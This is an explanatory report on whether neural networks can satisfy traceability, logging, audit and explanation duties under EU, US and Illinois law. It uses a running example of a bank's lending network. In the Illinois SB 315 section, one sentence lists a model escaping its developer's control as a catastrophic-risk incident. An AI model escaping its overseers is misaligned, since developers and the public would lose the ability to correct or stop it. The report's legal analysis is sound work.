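# Traceability and Audit Requirements for AI: Can Today's Neural Networks Meet Them?

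## What do traceability and auditability mean, and why might neural networks fail them?

Lawmakers, standards bodies and expert groups ask that artificial intelligence (AI) systems be traceable and auditable. A system is traceable if records allow someone to reconstruct how its makers built it and what it did. It is auditable if an independent party can check it, and the organisation behind it, against a stated standard. Accountants and hospitals have long faced comparable demands. For AI, the demands began as voluntary guidance and have since entered binding law, including the EU's AI Act.

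Most of the doubt about whether AI can comply concerns neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training on data. People don't write its rules, and they can't fully work out its behaviour by reading the weights. Between 2016 and 2019, several critics concluded that European rules would in effect keep neural networks out of important decisions, or even make them illegal. Whether the rules would have these effects depends a good deal on what "traceable" means, and people have used the word in at least three ways.

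### How a network learns

A bank might want a program to judge loan applications. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule, for instance "refuse if debt payments exceed 40% of income", and anyone who reads the code can find it. To build a neural network, the bank instead collects, say, 100,000 old applications, each with twenty figures about the applicant and a note of whether that person repaid.

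The network consists of layers of simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that merely turns negative numbers into zero. The first layer takes in the twenty figures, each later layer takes in the outputs of the layer before it, and the last unit produces a number between 0 and 1 that the bank reads as the chance of default. Training then sets the weights:

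1. The program fills in the weights at random, so its first scores are worthless.
2. It scores a batch of old applications and compares the scores with what the borrowers did. A formula, the loss *L*, condenses the errors into one number.
3. For every weight *w* it calculates the slope ∂*L*/∂*w*, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little.
4. It moves every weight a small step downhill: new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a step size that the engineers choose.
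5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 on further batches, often many thousands of times, until its scores stop improving on applications that the engineers held back.

Deep learning is the name for this procedure in networks with many layers.

No one decides what a particular weight should be. Even a small version of the bank's network, with two layers of 64 units between input and output, has 5,569 adjustable numbers, and large language models have billions. Income enters all 64 units of the first layer, and each of those feeds all 64 units of the second, so the effect of income on the score depends on the other nineteen figures. No weight stands for "too much debt". The engineers can see every number and repeat the arithmetic, but they have no shorter statement, like the 40% rule, of what the arithmetic amounts to.

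The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission, also attributes the problem to the values that training leaves in a network, which are "difficult to correlate with the results". It adds that small changes in the input sometimes change the output dramatically, as when a system mistakes a school bus for an ostrich.

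### Nobody understands it, or nobody may look

People call such a system a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot readily understand how it turns one into the other. They also use the term for a different kind of system, one whose owner understands it well enough but keeps its workings secret.

Computer scientists call a model a black box because of its form, whether or not the public can see it. *Explaining the Black Box* (de Streel, Bibal and colleagues, 2020) defines an interpretable model as one with a simple formula, such as a linear model, or one that people can draw in a readable form, such as a decision tree. A black-box model has neither. By that definition, a five-question decision tree is interpretable even if the company keeps it secret from the applicants it turns down. A neural network can be a black box even when its weights are published, since people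 who download them learn very little about why it behaves as it does.

The two conditions need different remedies. A legislator can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, to everyone or only to an inspector, or can allow some secrecy to remain. De Streel and colleagues cite a 2019 EU regulation that requires search engines to describe the main parameters behind their rankings, but does not require them to reveal their algorithms where that would help people manipulate the results. If the owner does not understand the system either, an order to disclose cannot produce that understanding.

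### Three things that "traceable" may mean

Suppose the bank's network turns a woman down and she asks the bank to account for the decision. The bank could give her, or a regulator, any of the following.

One is a *development record*, which covers the data, code, settings, tests and decisions that went into making the system. Here it would show where the 100,000 applications came from, which ones the team threw out, how the network performed on the held-back cases and who approved its launch.

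Another is an *event log*, the automatic record of what the system received, did and produced while in use. It would hold the time, the network's version, her twenty figures, the score and what the loan officer then did.

She probably wants *reasons for the decision*, an account of why this system gave this output for this input. For example, a recent change of address and a high card balance might together have pushed her score over the limit.

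Developers can write the first kind of document because it describes their own work, and a computer can produce the log by copying numbers, so neither requires anyone to interpret the network's weights. Giving reasons for a decision does require this, or a substitute for it. De Streel and colleagues mention two substitutes that work from outside the model: visualisation, and approximation by a simpler model that people can read. With an approximation, the bank is strictly speaking explaining the simpler model, and has to hope that the network behaves the same way.

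Records can still settle many disputes. If the log shows that someone entered the woman's monthly income in the box for yearly income, she can get the decision reversed without understanding how the network works. But if all twenty figures are right, the log and the development record don't explain why she got that score.

### Auditability does not presuppose an explanation

The literature is fairly clear about auditability. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define it as the capacity of a system, and of the processes around it, to be evaluated systematically and independently against predefined standards, "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". They say that documentation, traceable data, access to logs and information about the model make this possible. They see formal oversight as a recourse when explanation is lacking.

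One of their examples is COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its vendor kept the formula secret. Journalists at ProPublica compared defendants' scores with what they later did and reported bias against defendants of colour, a finding the vendor disputed. The journalists could make this comparison without knowing how COMPAS arrived at any one score.

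Auditability does not by definition require an explanation of the network's decisions, but the standard used in the audit can require one. If the standard is that men and women with the same repayment history must get loans at similar rates, an auditor of the bank needs outcomes and little else. But if every refused applicant must receive the true grounds for the refusal, the auditor cannot certify the network until somebody can produce those grounds.

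Opacity can also hinder audits that don't require explanations of a model's decisions. Verma and colleagues consider the lack of explainability in black-box models a significant barrier, but they also attribute much of the problem to organisations. Companies keep incomplete documentation and poor logs, and developers who work on several projects at once regard record-keeping as slow and optional. A firm could fail an audit for these reasons even if its model were a simple decision tree.

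### The expert group's two wordings

The Commission set up its expert group in June 2018, with members from universities, companies, consumer organisations and trade unions. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group's work, describes it in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group had nine months to write non-binding guidelines and had to adopt them by consensus. It published the draft on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments, including some from businesses, and delivered the final text on 8 April 2019.

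The draft lists "Traceability & Auditability" as a single item among its technical methods, under which systems should document their decisions and the whole process behind them. The group conceded that a trace "is not (always) able to tell us *why*" a system reached a decision, but it can show how the decision came about, which would help people reason about errors and make audits easier. The group thought auditability was to some extent "reachable today". Based on this passage alone, a development record and an event log would be enough to meet the requirement.

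Other parts of the same draft suggest a different reading. In the checklist at the end, the first question under "Traceability" is about the "reasons/criteria behind outcomes of the product". The remaining questions under that heading cover how developers trained and tested the system, with separate questions for systems that learn from data, which suggests that the group did not intend to exclude such systems. In a summary of the guidance, the group asks developers to make individual decisions traceable to inputs such as data and pre-trained models, "to the extent possible". In a passage on explanation, the group wrote that no system counts as trustworthy unless people can find out why it behaved as it did, and in the same paragraph called this an open challenge for neural networks. Taken literally, those two sentences imply that no neural network was yet trustworthy. The draft could therefore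 support the incompatibility claim, though more through its requirements for explanation than through its account of traceability.

The final text differs in several places:

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the two terms | One joint technical method | Traceability belongs to transparency, auditability to accountability |
| What to document | The decisions and the whole process that yielded them | Datasets, data gathering and labelling, algorithms, and the decisions |
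| What a trace offers | How a decision came about, not always why | "Identification of the reasons why an AI-decision was erroneous" |
| Systems that nobody can explain | No exception | Traceability, auditability and open communication may take the place of an explanation |

The last row matters most. In the passage that de Streel and colleagues quote, the group now accepted that an explanation of why a model gave a particular output "is not always possible". It called these cases black boxes and said they need special attention. Other measures "may be required" for them, the first two examples being traceability and auditability, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. De Streel and colleagues read this as making auditability a possible alternative to explaining a decision to users. This implies that a trace need not contain the reasons for a decision, since otherwise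 it could not replace them when they are missing.

The concession is limited, because the final text says that how much explanation a system needs depends on the context and on how severe the consequences of an error would be. The group also added a section on trade-offs at commenters' request. Smuha quotes its conclusion that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". A network that nobody can explain might therefore be acceptable for some uses but not others.

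The final wording on traceability is arguably less careful than the draft. The final paragraph, reproduced in PANELFIT, a set of guidelines on data protection in research, omits the draft's caveat about how and why. According to the paragraph, documentation will reveal the reasons for errors. This is a weaker claim than saying it will reveal the reasons for every decision, since an error may come from a mistyped income or a mislabelled batch of training data, and records can expose both. But the final text is still ambiguous, because elsewhere the group wrote that people must be able to have an AI system's decisions "understood and traced", as if the two were one demand.

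In June 2019 the same experts went beyond the voluntary guidelines and recommended that EU institutions consider making traceability and auditability mandatory for AI systems that could significantly affect human lives.

### The claim that such rules would outlaw deep learning

Critics had already objected to another text, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 and which took effect on 25 May 2018. When an organisation makes a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, the GDPR requires it to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". A recital, a passage of the preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". De Streel and colleagues note that the articles do not explicitly require such an explanation, though one may interpret them that way.

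Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, took the strict reading of the GDPR. In January 2018 he warned on Twitter that it was "making deep learning illegal", as reported in Synced's *Will New EU Regulations Starve Data-Hungry Deep Learning Models?* Two months later the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published an argument that didn't depend on deep learning being illegal. In *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI*, Wallace and Castro (2018) argued that accuracy and transparency inherently trade off. They predicted that companies that had to explain their decisions would switch to algorithms that are easier to explain but more often wrong, resulting in unfair decisions for the people the law was meant to protect.

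The argument is that the law entitles people to reasons when a machine turns them down, but a trained network holds weights, and even careful record-keeping cannot turn weights into reasons. The company could explain a simpler model that imitates the network, but that explanation would describe the imitation, not the network that made the decision. It could instead replace the network with a model that people can read, but that model would make more mistakes. On this argument, the rule either keeps neural networks out of the decisions that matter most to people or makes those decisions worse.

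Domingos's warning concerns only the reasons for a decision, so it doesn't apply to a duty to document training data or log scores. Even on his reading of the law, "illegal" is too strong, because the GDPR's duty covers only certain automated decisions about people. Synced pointed out that users of machine translation care about the result and very little about how the system produced it. Thomas Dinsmore, then at the software company Cloudera, answered that a duty to explain applies to the system that makes the decision and need not dictate how data scientists train their models. The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that by the same reasoning human intelligence would be illegal, since nobody can explain it either. His reply doesn't refute the demand for reasons, but it raises the question of why a loan officer's account of her own judgement should count for more than a machine's.

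Wallace and Castro almost explicitly relied on this meaning. They objected to detailed explanations of individual decisions, and in the same paper proposed that companies should satisfy the GDPR with "a basic description of how an algorithm works and what data it uses", which is a small part of a development record. Their argument also holds only if the trade-off is real and large, which is an empirical question. The expert group wrote in its final text that such trade-offs "might have to be made", which is weaker than calling them inherent.

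*GDPR regulations put premium on transparent AI*, a TechTarget article published as the GDPR took effect, describes neural networks as "not appropriate for functions where traceability is critical". The wording is the reporter's paraphrase, in a passage that draws on Vikram Mahidhar of the consultancy Genpact. Mahidhar allowed that speed may sometimes matter more than detailed tracking of decisions. For example, a bank that suspects money laundering can use a network to sift millions of data points and leave human analysts to examine what remains. Another executive in the article posed a hypothetical choice between a model with 95% accuracy and no explainability and one with 90% accuracy and good explainability.

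Traceability here again means the reasons for a decision. The consultants found that neural networks lacked a path from input to conclusion that a person could follow. The advice would make little sense if traceability meant an event log, since a bank can log a neural network's inputs and scores as easily as those of any other program. Later in the same article, however, the reporter advised companies to document how people design, train and operate their models, so that the companies could explain the process to a regulator. A company can at least attempt such documentation for a neural network.

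## What do current laws require to be recorded, audited and explained?

Recent AI laws mostly require development records, event logs and outside checks. The duty to give a person reasons for a decision comes mainly from older data protection and credit laws, and it applies to neural networks as it does to any other program.

The EU's AI Act puts most of its record-keeping duties on providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own lending network is both. The duties are heaviest for *high-risk AI systems*, which are used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring or credit, or in a regulated product.

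| Provision | Who must act | What they must keep or provide | For how long | Reasons for a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV | Provider of a high-risk system | Development record | 10 years from market release | No |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Event log | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months | No |
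| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | Instructions and design features that let people interpret outputs | 10 years for the instructions, as part of the development record | Not as such |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Development record and a public summary of training data | No period in the article | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Explanation on request | No period in the article | In part |
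| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Report of a yearly third-party audit | While the model is in use, plus five years | No |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Organisation that controls the personal data | Meaningful information about the logic, on request | No period in the articles | Yes |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender | Main reasons for refusing credit | 25 months for consumer credit | Yes |

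### The postponed dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties would otherwise have applied to systems in the listed uses from 2 August 2026, nine days after the amendment appeared in the Official Journal. According to the preamble, lawmakers postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

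A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect for its type of system is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The bank could therefore launch its network in November 2027 and not have to keep any of the high-risk records until it significantly changes the network's design. The wording does not specify whether retraining the same layers on newer loan applications would count as such a change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

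Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, and the GDPR has applied since 2018. In December 2026, a European bank that uses a neural network to decide on loans must already be able to explain a refusal, but the AI Act does not yet require the bank to log it.

### What the provider must document

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the documentation must show that the system complies and give authorities the information they need to assess compliance "in a clear and comprehensive form". Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

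The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. The bank would have to describe where its 100,000 old applications came from and how staff selected, labelled and cleaned them. It would have to name any pre-trained components, set out the network's architecture and report the computing resources used for training. It would also have to state what it designed the network to optimise for (here, the loss formula) and what it assumed about the people the network would score. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. Accuracy figures must cover particular groups of applicants as well as applicants overall. The bank must also add any changes it makes after launch.

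A bank that kept notes during development could write all of this. The harder part would be describing "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and "the relevance of the different parameters", which the annex also requires of providers. The annex lists both phrases under design specifications, next to the designers' choices and their rationale. This suggests that "parameters" means things people decided, such as which inputs to use, and not the network's weights, which are thousands of numbers that nobody chose. On a stricter reading, the bank would have to test the finished network to show how much each input affects the scores, but it still would not have to explain any single applicant's score.

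A bank that buys a model depends on the supplier for much of this information. Article 25, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply. Under a related rule, if a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it had clearly specified that the system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

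The provider must keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, so this duty can end while the system is still in use.

### What the system must log

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime, to give "a level of traceability of the functioning" that suits its purpose. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after launch, and help the deployer monitor its operation. None of these purposes requires the log to contain the reasons for an output.

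The article has no general list of what to record. Its wording alone does not require the bank's log to contain the applicant's twenty figures, the network's version or even the score, although the bank could hardly monitor the network without them.

Only one group of systems has a prescribed minimum. Remote biometric identification systems compare people's faces or other bodily features with a database, typically at a distance and without those people taking an active part. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, their logs must at least show:

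- when each use started and ended
- which reference database the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- who verified the result

The last item refers to a separate safeguard in Article 14. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two competent people must each verify and confirm it. EU or national law can waive the second person's check as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work. For a face match, lawmakers therefore relied on human review, and nobody has to explain why the network treated two images as the same person. The minimum log also omits faces that produced no match, which an investigator would need to find people the system missed.

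Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other law, particularly on data protection, may set a different period. The ten-year rule does not cover logs. If the refused woman complained after eight months, the development record would still exist, but a company that kept logs only for the minimum period might have deleted the log of her application. A regulator could argue that six months was too short for a lending system. Banks must also keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may require a longer period.

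### Who checks the records

Under the AI Act, an authority can demand the documentation and logs with a reasoned request. Before launch, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the high-risk requirements. For most listed uses, including credit and hiring, Article 43 lets the provider do this assessment itself. The Act requires records that an outsider could audit, but it generally does not require a third-party audit for these uses.

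The 2026 amendment gives the Commission's AI Office more intrusive powers over the systems it supervises directly. The office may appoint independent experts and auditors, and may order a company to retain data and to provide access to its systems and "explanations relating to" them. The amendment does not specify how deep these explanations must go, so an account of how engineers built and tested a network might be enough.

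### Enough transparency to interpret an output

Articles 13 and 14 require more than keeping records but less than giving reasons. A provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

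Interpreting an output can require less than explaining it. To interpret a score of 0.12, a loan officer needs to know that it means a 12% chance of default, how often such estimates are wrong, and for which applicants the network is less reliable. The provider can get this information from tests, but the officer cannot learn from it why this applicant scored 0.12 and the previous one 0.05.

The text supports this modest reading fairly well. Instructions for use must describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". The reference to available tools also implies that the duty depends on the state of the art. A regulator could still argue that an officer who does not know what drove a score cannot use it appropriately, because she cannot tell a sound refusal from a mistaken one. The word "sufficiently" in Article 13 leaves room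 for that argument. Technical standards might reduce that room, but their delay was one reason the rules were postponed.

### General-purpose models and their training data

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for providers. A provider must document how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give this documentation to authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content.

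Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information public, are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary, presumably because published weights do not show what data the model was trained on.

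The summary is a limited statement of data provenance, meaning where training data came from, under what terms, and how people changed it before use. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires it to cover every stage of training, including later fine-tuning. The first part identifies the provider and the model and places the amount of each type of data, such as text or images, in one of three very broad ranges. The second part lists the main datasets and describes the other data, including content scraped from websites, data from users and data generated by other AI models. The last part covers how the provider respected copyright and removed illegal content.

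For scraped content, the provider must name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies may name the top 5%, or 1,000 domains. The notice does not have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources, and providers may describe some privately obtained datasets only in general terms to protect trade secrets.

A novelist therefore cannot tell from the summary whether a company used her book, though she may learn that it scraped a site where the book appeared. If the site is not listed, the notice recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped it, but this is voluntary. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, without checking the works one by one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

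A company can meet these duties without understanding the finished model. It may find them difficult because it kept poor records of its data, or unwelcome because it considers its sources valuable secrets.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden). The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, 2026, *IL SB0315*).

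The audit duty covers only *large frontier developers*, which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It does not apply to the bank in the example. The law deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

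From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces such risks. Each must also hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on that date or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and where and why it has materially deviated. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them real authority. The audit report must also disclose the auditor's methods, the nature of the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

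The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the findings. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors often lack AI expertise and safety researchers often lack audit experience.

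Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. Only the attorney general can sue, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

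This audit examines the organisation, checking whether the company ran the risk assessments it promised, reported incidents on time and gave the responsible staff enough power. The company can pass without anyone knowing why its model produced a particular answer. The auditor also judges the company partly against a framework that the company wrote itself. The law prescribes the topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, but gives the company considerable freedom in setting those thresholds. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework might therefore do better in the audit than one that sometimes breaks a demanding framework. There could be disputes over whether "all materials" includes the model's weights or permission to run tests on it, since checking compliance may not require either.

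California and New York have similar laws on frameworks and incident reports, but neither requires an audit. California's has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Two California bills have addressed who may check AI systems and what legal weight those checks have. The 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certification give developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence. Neither bill's provisions depend on whether anyone can explain a system's outputs.

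### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in one of the listed uses, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, that person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of what part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

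The second phrase refers to the deployer's decision, which may involve more than the network's output. If a loan officer weighed the score against a letter from the applicant's employer, the bank can describe both and say how much each counted. But if the bank refuses everyone who scores above 0.10, the score is more or less the whole decision, and "Your score was 0.12" would name the main element but explain very little. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, argues that Article 86 must give people enough insight to challenge a decision effectively. A score alone would not give them that. The text of Article 86 does not go so far, and a court may have to decide how much the person is entitled to learn about the score.

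AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect. The article covers only high-risk systems, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence where it provides that right. Article 86 does help some people the GDPR does not cover, because it includes decisions in which a human played a real part.

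It is also unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The 2026 amendment postponed the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in another chapter, where the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. On a literal reading, the right already exists. A deployer could argue, however, that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect in December 2027, so the right applies to no system before then.

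### What the GDPR requires after the 2025 ruling

Article 15 of the GDPR requires organisations to provide meaningful information about the logic involved in fully automated decisions with significant effects, which Article 22 restricts. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore cannot necessarily avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

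How much the company must explain remained in dispute until 27 February 2025, when the same court ruled in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would let her understand the decision.

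This makes it much harder to argue, as some had since 2016, that the GDPR requires only a general description of a system. It also means a bank could not comply by handing over its network's weights.

The judges did, however, suggest a form of explanation that a neural network can support. They wrote that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The bank could take the woman's figures from its log, change one or two at a time and rerun the saved network. It might then tell her that she would have got the loan if her card balance had been €2,000 lower. The bank doesn't have to read the weights to do this, but it does need the exact version of the network and her exact inputs. It must also run new calculations, because the log doesn't contain them. Such an answer may not satisfy every court, since it doesn't show how the network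 combined her figures. The words "actually applied" also pose a problem for a company that explains a simpler imitation of its network instead of the network itself.

A company that invokes trade secrets to withhold information must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

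American law has imposed a narrower duty on lenders for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a consumer must notify her, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the reasons or tell her that she can request them. The duty applies to both human and automated decisions.

The lender must give the true principal reasons, and they must be specific. It may not just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But the regulation's official commentary doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence" without saying that she had lived at her address for too short a time. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help anyone.

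Finding the true main factors is harder for a neural network than for the scorecards that lenders used when the rules took shape. A scorecard awards points for each factor, and the commentary describes a simple method for finding the main ones. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. A network awards no points, so the lender has to calculate each input's influence in some other way, and the notice is accurate only if that calculation is correct.

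In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a circular that a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change, so lenders must still give applicants reasons in 2026. They must also keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and the notice for 25 months, over four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

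### Which duties a black box can meet with records alone

A provider could meet the AI Act's duties on documentation, logging and retention for a network that nobody understands, if regulators read "the relevance of the different parameters" as referring to design. The same holds for the duties on general-purpose models and for the Illinois audit. Articles 13 and 14 require test results and clear instructions as well as records. They probably do not require explanations of individual outputs, though this is the least settled part of the Act.

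After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the GDPR requires somebody to work out which facts about a person led to the result. So do the American rules on refusing credit, and so does Article 86 where the deployer simply follows the score. Records alone will not satisfy these requirements, because a log contains only the facts and the result. None of these laws prohibits neural networks as such, but a lender that cannot find out which factors counted against an applicant cannot lawfully use its network to refuse her credit.

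## Can the making of a neural network be traced?

A developer can record nearly every step in the making of a neural network, but must do so at the time, because nobody can recover much of that history from the finished weights. Many developers keep no such records or keep them private. It is much harder to trace a particular output back to the training examples that influenced it, and for large models researchers can so far only estimate which ones did.

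### From raw data to release

The bank's lending network was trained once, on one set of old applications. If the bank also wanted a chatbot for mortgage questions, it would probably start from a language model that another company had trained on web text. Several organisations would then each hold part of the chatbot's history.

The bank would adapt the model by *fine-tuning* it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. It might also train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, which developers call *distillation*. Or it might merge several models by averaging their weights, without further training.

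| Step | What the developer can record | What is hard to recover later |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Address, date, terms of use and a copy of each page or file | What a page contained, if nobody kept a copy |
| Filtering | The filtering code, its settings and the documents it removed | Why a document is missing, if only the final set survives |
| Training run | Code, software versions, hardware, order of the data, and saved copies of the weights along the way (checkpoints) | The exact run, since a rerun usually gives slightly different weights |
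| Fine-tuning | The exact starting model, the new examples and the settings | The data behind the starting model, if its maker kept it private |
| Training on another model's outputs | The prompts, the outputs, and the other model's name, version and date | Which version answered, if its provider changed it unannounced |
| Merging | The models and the share of each | The history of any model that came without one |
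| Release | Test results, pass marks, who approved the model, and any compressed copies | Why this candidate was chosen over the others |

Tracing how a neural network was made is mostly bookkeeping, and software for it exists. Experiment trackers save the settings and results of each run, and dataset tools give each version of a dataset a fixed label. The records tend to fail where a developer depends on somebody else. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a data supplier may change how it cleans its data without telling anyone, and the change then enters the next training set unnoticed. They also cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, while users had no public list of changes. A developer who trained a model on GPT-4's answers during those months could have recorded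 the date of each answer, but not what had changed inside GPT-4.

### Why ordinary software is easier to trace

Programmers can set up the process that turns source code into a finished program so that the same inputs always produce exactly the same file. An outsider can then repeat the build and compare the two files by their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it. If the hashes match, the outsider can confirm that the program came from the declared source code without trusting the company's records.

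Repeating the training normally can't confirm how a model was made, because two runs of the same procedure produce slightly different weights, for reasons the next section explains. A mismatch therefore proves nothing. Cesarano and Monperrus call the training record "the only authoritative account" of how a model came to be.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe a wider "traceability gap". They call a model traceable if people can list and verify everything it came from and everything that others made from it. An ordinary program is relatively easy to trace because each build step has a predictable result and a clear origin. A merged model has several parent models, possibly from different companies, and none of the steps that made them can be repeated exactly. Cesarano and Monperrus also want the record to include the decisions about safety thresholds, because those decisions influenced which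 candidate the company released.

This standard is stricter than the development record required by the AI Act, since the Act doesn't require a provider to list every model later derived from its own. But the stricter standard has a practical purpose. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a set of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Nobody could list all of those models, because no software linked the dataset to what people had built from it.

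The conventional software around a model is much better documented. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems, and found that it depended on 11,508 software packages. They could count the packages because programmers declare them in machine-readable files.

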